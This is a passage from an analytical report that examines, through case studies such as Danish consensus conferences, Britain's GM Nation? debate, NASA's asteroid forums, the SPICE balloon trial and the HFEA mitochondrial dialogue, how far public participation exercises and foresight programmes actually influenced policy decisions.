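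The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. The parliamentary record supports a smaller claim than the usual account, in which the panel objected to the genetic engineering of animals and parliament then ended public funding for it. Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1986) shows that the education minister, Bertel Haarder, asked parliament in November 1986 to back a new biotechnology research programme. The government set aside 500 million kroner for it over four years. Folketinget's *Betænkning over forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), the parliamentary research committee's report on the proposal, dated 7 May 1987, states that the programme could not support genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals, and that work on higher animals had to stay at the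 level of cells.

This was a real restriction, but it applied to one new programme and still allowed some animal research. The committee said nothing about money from other public sources.

The committee's report doesn't mention the consensus conference either. It names two organisations that had written to the committee, the Danish engineers' association and the environmental group Noah. In March, Noah had criticised a growth hormone that makes cows give more milk and had asked about the ethics of using it. Members of seven parties signed the report, so the lay panel was not alone in its wariness about animals. In the 1985–86 parliamentary session, before the first consensus conference, Danish politicians had also debated whether to require official approval for gene splicing, including in animals.

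The panel may still have influenced the committee. Its members knew the Danish Board of Technology, which organised the conference, and in the same report they backed 3 million kroner for the Board to spend that year on public information and technology assessment. But the usual account is right only if the panel's view reached the committee before 7 May and changed what it was going to write. A draft or letter showing this would be good evidence. Without one, it is at least as likely that the panel and the politicians felt the same unease.

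The evidence that Danish consensus conferences had influence is stronger for the conferences as a group. Joss surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998). He concluded that lay participation helps parliament assess a technology but does not replace parliament's own assessment, and that it works better where civil society is strong. Guston cites Joss's findings that the conferences influenced debates within parties and in parliament, and that a 1989 conference on human genome research led to legislation.

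The Danish organisers had two advantages that later imitators often lacked. Parliament had set up the Danish Board of Technology, so the advice had an obvious recipient, and the Board could ask questions while the answers could still affect policy. In 1995, according to its *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, the Board asked a panel whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all, with decisions in parliament still to come. Lars Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, wrote that lay panels have "large political credibility", which a single academic can never get. That credibility would help a panel change a minister's mind, but it would also make the panel useful to a minister who had already decided. The government still dissolved the Board in 2011, after more than 20 consensus conferences. A private foundation took over its work, according to Participedia,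 an online collection of participation cases.

### GM Nation? and the British decision of 2004

Britain held a far larger exercise, a public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. By 2002 the government was running farm trials of the crops, and campaigners were tearing some of them up. The government also faced the mistrust that followed mad cow disease. An advisory commission recommended the debate, and the government agreed to pay for it alongside a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, the government pledged to consider the public's views as well as its expert advisers' when deciding whether to allow commercial growing.

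The main part of the debate, called GM Nation?, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, give the organisers' figures. Six national meetings drew about 1,000 people. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups held over 600, for a total of about 20,000 participants. The website had more than 24,000 visitors, and people returned 36,553 questionnaires.

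Anyone could attend the meetings, so the organisers also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population as a check. They met in ten small groups, researched the subject on their own for two weeks and then met again. Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge, later said that the public felt a general unease and showed little support for growing GM crops commercially any time soon. She said that people already involved in the issue were much more hostile. The others were more open-minded but still very cautious, and there were signs that their hostility deepened as they learned more.

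The extent of public hostility to GM food remained in dispute. Rowe and colleagues commissioned an opinion survey that put the debate's questions to a representative sample, and found that participants were more negative about GM food than the public as a whole. The debate therefore exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, as FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported. An opposition spokesman nevertheless treated the self-selected participants as representative when he told Parliament that the debate had shown 90% of the public to be against growing GM crops commercially.

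Beckett announced the decision to Parliament on 9 March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, and would accept the GM maize in principle, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow the maize as it was grown in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. The companies holding the permit would have to monitor changes in weedkiller use on ordinary maize, and supply new evidence if they wanted to renew the permit in 2006.

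The decision distinguished between crops, which is the best clue to what drove it. The public was uneasy about GM crops in general, whereas the farm trials had compared how particular crops affected wildlife, and Beckett said that she had based her conclusions on expert advice about the trials. The scientists published the main results after the debate had ended, so participants could not discuss the evidence behind the decision. Rowe and colleagues judged that GM Nation? had only a minor influence, because the government set policy according to other concerns and with no clear input from the debate.

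Leaked minutes from a cabinet sub-committee suggest the same. According to the opposition spokesman, who quoted them in Parliament, ministers noted that the public was unlikely to be receptive to the decision and discussed preparing key members of Parliament for it. They seem to have understood what the public had said but treated it as a problem of presentation.

Ministers defended themselves in two ways that don't fit together well. Beckett said the advisory commission had never intended a referendum and had wanted to explore the range of public concerns. That is accurate and a fair reply to anyone who expected the majority to decide. But another minister, Elliot Morley, went further in May and said that the public response "has shaped our response", according to Hansard (2004). It most likely influenced the plans to keep GM and other crops apart, compensate farmers whose crops were contaminated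 and label products clearly. Participants would have recognised their concerns in these plans. However, the advisory commission had also recommended rules for keeping crops apart, and European law already set a labelling threshold.

European law also limited what the debate could change. Member states decided together which crops to allow, based on a safety assessment of each one, and could not refuse a crop because of a general dislike of the technology. This resembles Wynne's complaint that institutions invite the public to discuss risks but not purposes. In GM Nation?, however, the organisers let the public frame the questions, and the focus narrowed only afterwards, when ministers had to turn the answers into a decision.

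Three weeks after the announcement, the German company Bayer dropped its plan to sell the maize in Britain, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. No GM crop was grown commercially, which is roughly what most participants had wanted. This outcome was largely due to factors other than the debate, because Beckett had tied one condition to the trials and the other to worries about the European phase-out of atrazine, a weedkiller used on ordinary maize. Comparing only the debate's findings with what farmers grew in 2005 would therefore make the debate look like a complete success when its influence was more limited.

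The debate did little to win acceptance from campaigners. In FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004), the director of Friends of the Earth accused the government of showing "two fingers to the British public". The Flemish survey experiment would predict this reaction when a government asks for advice and doesn't take it, but a campaign group that had always opposed GM crops might have said the same without any debate.

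Some of the debate's weakness came from its design. The organisers agreed their objectives so late that the evaluators received a copy only after the first preparatory workshop. One of their signs of success was that the final report "could reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government", a test that almost any mention by a minister would meet. The organisers then had ten weeks to write the report. They did not know about many of the local meetings, and Rowe and colleagues concluded that these meetings had little if any effect on what the government read.

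### American panels without a client

The first American consensus conference took place near Boston in April 1997, on "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy". Universities, non-profit organisations and other sponsors recruited 15 local residents and spent about $64,000. After two preparatory weekends, the panel heard 16 speakers, seven of them from companies, and wrote a four-page statement. Among other things, the panel wanted telecommunications companies to use part of their profits to give more people access to the technology.

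Guston and his students interviewed 37 people seven to nine months later, including 14 of the 15 panellists and nearly all the experts and organisers. Guston distinguished four kinds of impact because earlier evaluations had tended to overlook what participants learned.

| Kind of impact | What counts | What Guston found |
|---|---|---|
| Actual impact | A change in a law, budget, regulation or other public decision | None that anyone could name |
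| General thinking | A change in the agenda, vocabulary or framing used by policymakers who did not take part | Little or nothing on telecommunications, some interest in citizens' panels |
| Training of knowledgeable personnel | Learning by the experts and organisers who took part | 3 of 20 learned about telecommunications, 11 of 20 about citizen participation |
| Interaction with lay knowledge | Learning by panellists and the wider public | 9 of 14 panellists learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications, while few outsiders heard of the panel |

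The second row is closest to conceptual influence. This influence mostly concerned the method, since a few federal agencies and foundations asked how to run their own panels. None of the three congressional staff members interviewed had learned anything about telecommunications from the panel or shared its report outside their own office.

Guston attributes this largely to the lack of a client. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and the decisions left to regulators were far more detailed than the panel's advice. The organisers had told the panellists which issues were coming up, but the panellists chose others. Wynne and Stirling would recommend letting citizens set the agenda, but here it took the panel further from any decision. A government promise to respond to whatever the panel raised might have prevented this, but no government had made one.

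The panellists did learn, though the results were less impressive than the organisers believed. One organiser had "no doubt" that the panellists felt more empowered, but only four of the 14 said so. People could also draw opposite conclusions from the same testimony. After hearing that there was no evidence that computers in schools improve learning, one organiser decided that connecting every school would waste money, but the panel recommended doing it.

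The panel did not change telecommunications policy, but it is unfair to fault the organisers for this because they had meant it mainly as a demonstration. Guston warned, however, that continuing to run panels without trying to give them an impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants". Several panellists had said that the chance to affect policy was critical to their taking part.

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008 brought together lay groups in six states to discuss human enhancement, the use of technologies such as nanotechnology to improve healthy people's abilities. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe it as the first nationwide consensus conference in the United States and a proof of concept. The organisers showed that people could deliberate across three time zones and that the format suited American political norms.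 Congress had encouraged such panels in a 2003 law on nanotechnology research but had not tied them to any particular decision. The forum is therefore good evidence that such an exercise is feasible, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one can change policy.

### France and the debate that opponents shut down

Consensus conferences can serve different purposes in different political systems. Dryzek and Tucker's *Deliberative innovation to different effect* compares conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States. Denmark actively includes social groups in policymaking, and the conferences were part of that process. In France the state used them more as a management tool, and in the United States advocates used them to argue their case.

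French opponents of nanotechnology had much the same suspicion about their government. In October 2009 the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent body that usually organises discussions of large building projects, opened a four-month national debate on nanotechnology at the government's request. It planned 17 public meetings around the country. Protesters, the best known from the Grenoble group Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, argued that the state had already decided to develop the technology and wanted the debate only to make people accept it. They shouted down speakers and forced the organisers to abandon some meetings. The organisers held some later discussions without an audience in the room.

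The protesters were largely right about the government's promotion of nanotechnology. In May 2009, five months before the debate opened, the government had announced a €70 million plan to turn nanotechnology research into products. There had also been a large public nanotechnology centre in Grenoble since 2006. Stopping this work would have meant reversing existing commitments, and if Collingridge's argument about timing is right, a late debate will rarely achieve that.

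Regulation was more open to influence from the debate, but less than it appeared. From 2013 France required companies to declare the nanomaterials they made, imported or distributed, one of the first rules of its kind. Parliament had already adopted compulsory declaration as a goal in an environmental law of August 2009, in the same article that called for the debate. At most, the debate could have affected details such as which substances to cover and how much to publish.

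The disruption also makes the debate harder to use as evidence. It shows that some people strongly believed the outcome was fixed, and that an exercise can fail to produce acceptance when people believe this. But it left a poor record of what less committed citizens thought, so there is little to compare with later policy. No one can know how the government would have treated a calm debate that ended in a clear demand for a moratorium.

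### Twelve responses to xenotransplantation

The Danish conference on genes, the British debate on crops and the French debate on nanotechnology differed in country, technology and method, so it is hard to tell which of these explains any difference in their effects. The European research project CIT-PART held the technology constant by studying xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal cells, tissues or organs into humans. Xenotransplantation might relieve the shortage of donor organs but could also pass animal viruses to people. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many governments had to decide whether to allow trials on patients. The researchers examined nine countries, the Vatican, the European Commission and the OECD, and interviewed 135 people.

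*Impact of Citizen Participation on Decision-Making in a Knowledge Intensive Policy Field*, CIT-PART's final report, states that only three of the 12 had official exercises with lay people.

| | Allowed trials with approval | Formal or informal moratorium | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official lay participation | Switzerland | Canada, Netherlands | None |
| No official lay participation | Britain, Italy, Latvia, the Vatican, European Commission, OECD | Denmark, Sweden | Austria |

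Two of the three cases with lay participation ended in a moratorium, compared with two of the nine without it. These numbers are far too small to show that public involvement makes governments more cautious or that governments listened to the public. Three cases picked at random from the 12 would include at least two with a moratorium about 24% of the time.

The Dutch government adopted its policy before the results of the public exercise were available, and the organisers had no concrete plan for feeding them into policy. The Swiss government had also settled its policy before the exercise there ended. This timing counts against the idea that either exercise changed policy. In both countries the public's conclusions agreed with what the government had already decided, so a study that only counted such matches would have recorded two successes. In Canada, participants in the public consultation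 opposed going ahead with trials and none took place, but the government never officially stated its policy, so it is hard to say why.

The same worries could have produced both the participatory exercises and the caution over xenotransplantation. Canada had recently had a scandal over blood infected with HIV, and officials feared that trust in regulation would fall further. The Dutch minister at first favoured a permissive policy, and consulted the public because parliament demanded a debate. In Switzerland, a campaign group had already started a discussion that reached parliament. Austria, where hardly anyone saw xenotransplantation as a political question, neither consulted lay people officially nor made a policy.

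CIT-PART's researchers found no unambiguous direct impact in any of the three countries, although policymakers in all three approved of the exercises. They did report broader effects, saying that the exercises made more people aware of the issue, changed relations between the groups involved and lent authority to some of the claims in the debate. Lending authority to a claim is closer to legitimation than to influence, unless the claim would otherwise have lost. The strongest of the broader effects is probably the lasting change in how Canadian health officials consult the public. *Institutional policy learning and public consultation*, Jones and Einsiedel's retrospective study of the Canadian consultation, notes that few evaluations look for such effects because they are so difficult to trace inside a bureaucracy.

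In this comparison, expert assessments had a strong impact in Denmark, Britain and the OECD, a weaker or mixed one in the European Commission and the Vatican, and no direct impact in Italy, Latvia and Sweden. Advisory bodies had more impact if they had a formal connection to policymaking, a suitable mandate and a reputation for competence and independence. Lay panels seldom have the first two, and this, rather than their lay membership, may explain some of their poor record. Academics ran further exercises in Austria, in Britain and at European level without linking them to policymaking, and CORDIS's *Participatory technology assessment*, the EU's summary of the project, confirms that these had no impact on policy.

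CIT-PART found so many cases with little or no public involvement because it started with a technology and looked at how each government had handled it. Most research starts with an exercise, and people tend to hear about an exercise because something seemed to come of it. Guston observed that other countries adopted consensus conferences because they had a good impression of Denmark's experience, although few of the conferences had been formally evaluated.

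Policy can match a panel's advice by chance. If a board runs 20 conferences that have no influence, but parliament happens to do what a panel wanted in one case out of ten, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Advocates will remember and retell that match, perhaps in good faith, while the conferences that led to nothing are forgotten. Denmark's Board held more than 20 conferences, so one famous story about animals would not be surprising even if the panels had changed nothing.

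Well-known cases can also make participatory exercises look less influential than they are. GM Nation? and the French debate became well known partly because they went badly, on subjects where campaigners were organised and governments had already invested a good deal. Less publicised exercises, such as the British dialogues run for a single regulator or funder, might have more influence.

A fairer sample would include every exercise a body had run and be chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes. Joss came closer than most by covering 13 of the Danish conferences. But he relied on what members of parliament told him, and the politicians who remember a conference may be the ones who found it useful.

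## Case studies of dialogues tied to one agency decision

Many of the national debates had no clear recipient, or came when the government had little room left to act. An agency can avoid both problems by asking the public about one specific choice and agreeing beforehand to receive the answer. NASA did this for an asteroid mission, and Britain's fertility regulator did it for a new treatment. A British research council made public dialogue a condition of a geoengineering trial. None of the three promised to follow what the public said.

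### Two ways to fetch a piece of an asteroid

In 2014 NASA was planning the Asteroid Redirect Mission, which would bring asteroid material into orbit around the moon for astronauts to study. Its engineers had worked out two versions. Under Option A, a robotic spacecraft would catch a whole asteroid about 10 metres across in an inflatable bag. Under Option B, it would use robotic arms to lift a boulder off a much larger asteroid.

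The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST), a group of American universities, science museums and think tanks, offered to consult the public on NASA's Asteroid Initiative. David Guston, who led the project, had blamed the weak effect of the 1997 panel near Boston largely on its lack of a client. This project had NASA as its client. In ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), he said that decision-makers learn what matters to "the citizens whose support they need", which presents consultation as a way to win support for decisions as much as a way to influence them. ECAST had planned its forums for December 2014, but according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, a joint account by organisers at NASA and ECAST, NASA's leaders asked for an earlier date so that the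 results could inform the choice.

*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 98 people met in Phoenix and 88 in Boston, for one day each. The organisers limited the number of space enthusiasts because NASA already knew their views. Of the 179 people who voted on the mission, 76% preferred Option B. The share was 91% in Boston but 62% in Phoenix, so if NASA had paid for only one forum, it could have formed quite a different impression of how strong the preference was.

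ECAST's coordinator, Mahmud Farooque, recalls that NASA needed more than percentages. His team used notes from individual tables to reconstruct how people had reached their choices, and NASA's specialists found this more persuasive than the vote. Participants thought Option B gave better control over which asteroid to visit and would do more to prepare for deflecting a dangerous one. ECAST delivered an interim report on 1 December, and NASA analysts summarised it for the managers comparing the options. NASA had meant to decide that month but took until March 2015, when it chose Option B.

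The managers had good engineering reasons for this choice. Robert Lightfoot, NASA's associate administrator, told reporters that more of Option B's technology would be useful on later human missions. A large asteroid would also offer several boulders to choose from, whereas astronomers had found few suitable small asteroids. The reasons SpaceNews reported did not include the forums. In December, NASA already seemed to be leaning towards Option B and was considering whether it was worth the extra cost of about $100 million. Jason Kessler, who ran the part of the asteroid programme that worked with ECAST, says the forum results were not part of the formal criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary.

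The best evidence of influence is a remark by Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer. He had expected the public to prefer Option B and did not think the forums were the deciding factor, but he called public support "definitely maybe what pushed it over the threshold". If he is right, the forums tipped a close decision towards Option B, the more expensive option. But he made the remark eight years later and hedged it. NASA would probably have chosen Option B anyway, though it was leaning that way in December, after the forums, so they may have contributed.

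The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, praised NASA in *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative*, arguing that the agency could have picked Option B on technical merits alone but could now also call the decision "socially robust". That praise fits legitimation almost perfectly, yet NASA made little effort to use this advantage. For *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward*, Torres and Fowler (2022) interviewed 12 people from NASA and ECAST and found that the NASA staff behind the forums had announced them on a web page instead of in a press release, to avoid alarming the agency's communications office. If NASA had mainly wanted public approval, it would have advertised the forums.

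The same interviews help explain why the question was so narrow. One NASA employee described a worry that the public might want something "180 degrees different" from what the agency had agreed with Congress and the White House. When ECAST drafted broad questions in the summer of 2014, programme leaders took them as a challenge to the mission itself. Kessler's team then kept to how NASA should capture an asteroid and left out why it should.

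Keith Cowing, a journalist who often criticises NASA, was wrong about the timing in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* (2015), and he later added that early results had reached NASA before the decision. But he also objected that participants had apparently seen only NASA's information about a mission that many scientists doubted. This objection is serious, because participants and managers who work from much the same technical information may well reach the same answer without either influencing the other. Tomblin and colleagues themselves suggested that future forums discuss the purpose of the missions. The Asteroid Initiative ended in 2017, before either option for the redirect mission had flown.

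### A balloon that never flew

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a British project that ran from 2010 to 2013, studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The researchers wanted to spray water through a hose from a balloon one kilometre up. The test would not have affected the climate, but it would have been Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology.

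The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the project's funders, would not let the trial start until the project passed a "stage gate" review. Slides on the project from the National Academies list the reviewers as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists. They asked, as any safety review would, whether the team had managed the risks and complied with regulations. They also asked whether the team had explained the project's purpose, considered where the technology might lead, and found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

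*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes workshops in which almost all the public participants were willing to let the SPICE trial go ahead, although very few were comfortable with ever using the technology. Campaigners were much more hostile, and more than 50 organisations signed an open letter demanding an end to the project. In September 2011 EPSRC postponed the trial because it thought the team had not done enough to communicate with the public or discuss the possible impacts. The team cancelled the trial in May 2012.

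People involved gave different reasons for the cancellation. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, blamed the wait for EPSRC's approval, saying in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". The other reason was a patent application that Hunt had filed with a consultant, Peter Davidson, and a Cambridge colleague. Tim Kruger, a mentor at the funding workshop, was unhappy that nobody had told him about the application. Scientific American's *Canceled* reported no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly. The team also pointed out that Britain had no adequate rules for such research.

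These explanations are compatible, but they imply different amounts of influence. The public dialogue made no difference if the patent alone ended the trial. But if the delay ended it, the requirement to consult changed the outcome, because the team would otherwise have launched in the autumn of 2011. Most plausibly, the review delayed the launch and the patent then made the trial harder to resume. In either case, the workshop participants did not stop the trial. Nearly all of them would have let the balloon fly, so a duty to consult can change a decision in a way that the people consulted did not ask for.

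The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), another of SPICE's funders, ran a public dialogue on geoengineering in 2010. It has since commissioned a new dialogue, on reflecting sunlight, so that public views could shape research priorities and principles from an early stage (NERC, 2026). The results therefore had a clear recipient in NERC. But the participants could not settle whether real-world experiments should take place, which was part of the question SPICE raised, because a separate public agency, ARIA, was already funding research that included them.

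### A new treatment and a change in the law

Faults in mitochondrial DNA can cause serious diseases that mothers pass to their children. Scientists had developed two techniques that move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics, could not license either as a treatment because, according to its *Third scientific review*, the law prohibited techniques that alter the mitochondrial DNA of an egg or embryo.

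Two government ministers asked the HFEA to run a public dialogue and report back in the spring of 2013. The HFEA ran it with Sciencewise, a government-funded programme that supports dialogues on science and technology. According to Participedia, the dialogue consisted of deliberative workshops, a representative survey, open meetings in London and Manchester, and a questionnaire that anyone could answer.

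In March 2013 the HFEA announced that it had found "broad public support" for the techniques. Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, replied that the HFEA's data showed something quite different. They disagreed partly about which data to count. As in GM Nation?, people who volunteered their views, in this case through the open questionnaire, were far more hostile than those in the survey and workshops. The HFEA had a reasonable case for giving the representative survey more weight, but "broad public support" is a poor summary of an exercise in which one of the main parts found the opposite.

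The results went into the HFEA's advice to the Department of Health, which drafted regulations, consulted on them and put them to Parliament. Both houses approved them in February 2015. Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue* (2015) called the public's views "crucial in supporting this policy amendment". This could mean that the public shaped the new rules or that it helped ministers get them through Parliament, and there is better evidence that it helped ministers.

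The main ideas in the rules predated the dialogue. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, concluded that the techniques would be ethically acceptable if they proved safe enough. It also advised that the law should not require donors to be identifiable to the resulting children, and the 2015 regulations gave those children only non-identifying information about the donor. Involve (2013), an evaluation of the dialogue, describes its original aims as helping the HFEA to understand matters such as the ethical issues, a much more limited task than drafting a law.

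Supporters of the techniques, however, used the results immediately. One statement collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, cited "broad public support" and the HFEA's advice in urging the government to change the law. This is evidence of how campaigners used the dialogue, but it doesn't show that the wider public became more accepting.

The dialogue could still have influenced whether the law changed at all. A clearly hostile result would have given opponents a strong argument, and ministers might have delayed or dropped the plan. But as with the Brussels transport panel, the power to stop a plan does not mean that approving it made a difference. Ministers already had favourable scientific and ethical advice and would probably have legislated without the dialogue, though perhaps more slowly. Members of Parliament voted by conscience rather than on party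 instructions, so public support may have reassured some who were undecided. Interviewing those members would be the best way to find out.

### Sciencewise and its evaluations

Sciencewise has run since 2004, and its many lesser-known dialogues offer a wider sample. According to the Government Science and Engineering blog's *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (2026), Sciencewise requires the dialogues it supports to have clear links to a policy decision and a clear audience for their results.

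*The future of science governance* (Macnaghten and Chilvers, 2014) compared 17 British public dialogues and found five recurring areas of concern, including the purposes of science, trust and inclusion. People kept raising these general points even though the dialogues covered different subjects, which suggests a limit to tying each dialogue to a single decision. A regulator that asks about one technique can act on comments about safety or licensing, but it has no authority over what British science is for. If participants question the purpose of the research, even a sincere regulator may only record their comments in an appendix, and the next agency to hold a dialogue will hear them again.

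Some critics suspect that this narrowness is deliberate. Pallett, who studied Sciencewise's work on climate policy, describes the criticism that public dialogues are like laboratory experiments, in that organisers control them closely to produce acceptable results. Pallett is less pessimistic, because even real experiments can go beyond the limits their designers set. The SPICE workshops are a modest example, since the immediate question was whether a balloon could spray water, but participants also said what they thought about cooling the planet with particles.

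Sciencewise pays for a good deal of evaluation, because each dialogue must have an independent evaluator, but little of it tests influence in the strict sense. Stotles' *Evaluation of a Sciencewise public dialogue on Ultra Processed Foods* puts the value of one such contract at £22,507.50. For that price, an evaluator can watch the meetings and interview some officials, but can hardly trace a policy through several years of drafts.

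Evaluations of the whole programme have faced a different problem, because part of the programme's job was to promote dialogue. The consultancy RPA independently reviewed the period from 2012 to 2015, when the programme's goals included making decision-makers and the public more accepting of dialogue. Another goal, to "demonstrate the effectiveness of dialogue processes", assumed that dialogue was effective.

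UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body through which the government funds Sciencewise, more recently asked the School of International Futures to review the programme and recommend future models, according to UKRI's *Research evidence and insight*. In autumn 2025, Sciencewise also ran a short online survey about its impact. As with the questionnaire about CIMULACT, people who had found the work useful were probably more likely to reply.

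### Open choices and small stakes

These cases suggest that a dialogue does better when a named body has an open choice to make. Having a named recipient clearly helps the results reach someone who can use them. NASA's managers received the forum results before they decided, and the HFEA's findings went directly into its advice to ministers. Whether having a named recipient also changes the decision is much less certain.

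Agencies may also choose to consult when they would accept any likely answer. In that case, the low stakes would explain both why they left the decision open and why they found the result easy to accept. The table shows what each agency risked.

| Agency | Choice | What an unwelcome answer would have cost the agency |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Option A or Option B | A less suitable design, but the mission would continue |
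| EPSRC | Whether to allow the SPICE balloon trial | One trial, while the rest of the research would continue |
| HFEA | Whether to advise allowing the new treatments | Little, because it would keep enforcing the existing law |

The stakes were small for the agencies but not for other people. Option B cost US taxpayers an extra $100 million, at least on paper, and families with mitochondrial disease had a great deal to gain or lose. Officials had estimated the benefit of the new treatments at £318 million over ten years. Under the rival explanation, then, agencies may consult on important matters but avoid questions whose answers could threaten their own programmes or their standing with the politicians who fund them.

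What happened inside NASA supports this explanation. The staff who wanted the forums had to reassure their managers one at a time, and participants were never asked whether the mission was worth flying. NASA has not repeated the exercise. Farooque says that other federal science agencies have since supported larger ones, but have not used them to inform decisions about their programmes. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) lists five forums on nuclear waste that ECAST had designed and scheduled for the US Department of Energy. A change of administration led to their cancellation before anyone met, so they never tested what the department would do with participants' answers to a difficult question.

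The South Korean decision on two nuclear reactors is the best evidence against the rival explanation. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on stopping their construction, but his government resumed it after participants in a deliberative poll recommended doing so. The stakes were high and the recommendation was unwelcome, at least officially. But builders had already spent heavily on the reactors, so the poll may have given the president a convenient way out of an expensive promise. In the British decision on GM crops, the stakes were also high and it was just as clear who would receive the results, but the public had much less influence.

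A dialogue on a difficult subject can still have low stakes for the body that runs it. Sciencewise and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics have run a dialogue on the rule that researchers may not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, according to Find Tender's *Sciencewise and Nuffield Council on Bioethics public dialogue on the 14-day rule*. The subject is among the most sensitive in British science policy, but only Parliament can change the rule, and the Nuffield Council can publish the public's views without having to act on them.

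Researchers cannot separate the two explanations without information about dialogues that never took place. Sciencewise could publish the proposals it turned down and the subjects that departments considered but withdrew. Researchers could then rate how much each question mattered to the department before looking at what happened. If departments regularly took high-stakes questions to the public and sometimes accepted unwelcome answers, the case for named decision-makers would be much stronger. If they withdrew most of those questions, dialogues tied to one decision would have a better record largely because of what agencies had been willing to ask.

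## Evaluations of foresight programmes and what officials say

An evaluation of a whole programme has to include its forgotten projects, so it avoids some of the bias of studying famous cases. Governments have run foresight programmes for more than 50 years, and a few researchers have examined what remained of them long afterwards.

### Two American states in the 1970s

In August 1970 Hawaii's governor, John Burns, convened a conference on what the state should be like in 2000. In 1974 Governor Daniel Evans of Washington State started Alternatives for Washington, which used citizens' meetings and public surveys to choose goals for the state. The writer Alvin Toffler called this kind of planning "anticipatory democracy".

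According to Nesta, Hawaii 2000 made policy more long-term for a while. This is a conceptual influence, and it apparently wore off. Comparing the participants' goals with conditions in Hawaii in 2000 would be a poor measure of their influence, because growth in an island state also depends on air fares and the mainland economy.

Both exercises also depended heavily on a governor. Evans, a Republican, left office in January 1977, and his Democratic successor had little reason to pursue goals collected under his name. Later European programmes also depended on political support. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013) reports that a change of government and the lack of a champion held up the results of Hungary's programme, and that elections in Germany sometimes led ministries to delay or shelve theirs.

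### National foresight, mostly without the public

European governments took up foresight on a large scale in the 1990s, mainly to set priorities for research and innovation. Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010) had only four public evaluations to work from when they assessed its effects in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*. Cassingena Harper's review for Nesta covered more countries, but many of the evaluations were light, and organisers had often evaluated their own programmes. She concluded that none had conclusively shown the ultimate effects governments hope for, such as better national performance in innovation.

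These programmes provide little evidence about public participation because few members of the public took part. Organisers who called foresight participatory usually meant that companies, researchers and officials had met.

| Programme | Who mainly took part | Reported effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, surveys since 1971 | Experts | Informed national science and technology plans |
| South Korea, 2008 | Experts | 90 of 200 selected technologies became national priorities |
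| Britain, from 2002 | Specialists and senior officials | New work within existing programmes |
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | Panels from research, industry and government | Passages reused in later strategies, few recommendations carried out |
| Sweden, 2002–2004 | Experts and interested organisations | Reviewers disagree |
| Malta, 2002–2004 | Politicians, officials and experts | An updated research and innovation strategy |
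| Germany's Futur, 2001–2005 | Experts and non-experts | Modest |

South Korea's uptake rate of 45% is due in large part to a 2001 law that required the government to hold regular foresight exercises and use the results in its science policy. Few citizens' panels have similar legal backing. Cassingena Harper reports doubts about whether the South Korean government, despite the law, would keep paying for foresight without more tangible results.

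Japan's foresight surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see how others have replied. Between 60% and 70% of the developments the surveys listed later came about in some form. This shows that the forecasts were reasonably accurate, but not whether they changed policy.

One British project has an unusually clear link to a budget. Experts studied the long-term risk of flooding, and the environment ministry used their work heavily in its own strategy. The Treasury said the project made an important contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept funding for flood management at the high level set two years earlier. This is better testimony than most because finance ministries seldom volunteer reasons for spending money. However, the project was carried out by experts, and the government might have kept the funding anyway. Havas and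 colleagues quote an official verdict on British foresight that "some or all of the successful outcomes might very well have transpired" without it.

The people who advise ministries often lead the foresight panels too, so when a panel's idea appears in a policy, it is hard to tell whether it came through the report or through its author advising the minister directly. Havas and colleagues reply that a vision many people have developed together differs from one adviser's idea because more people feel responsible for it. This is plausible, but that shared responsibility should lead to better implementation, and Hungary's programme did not see much of that.

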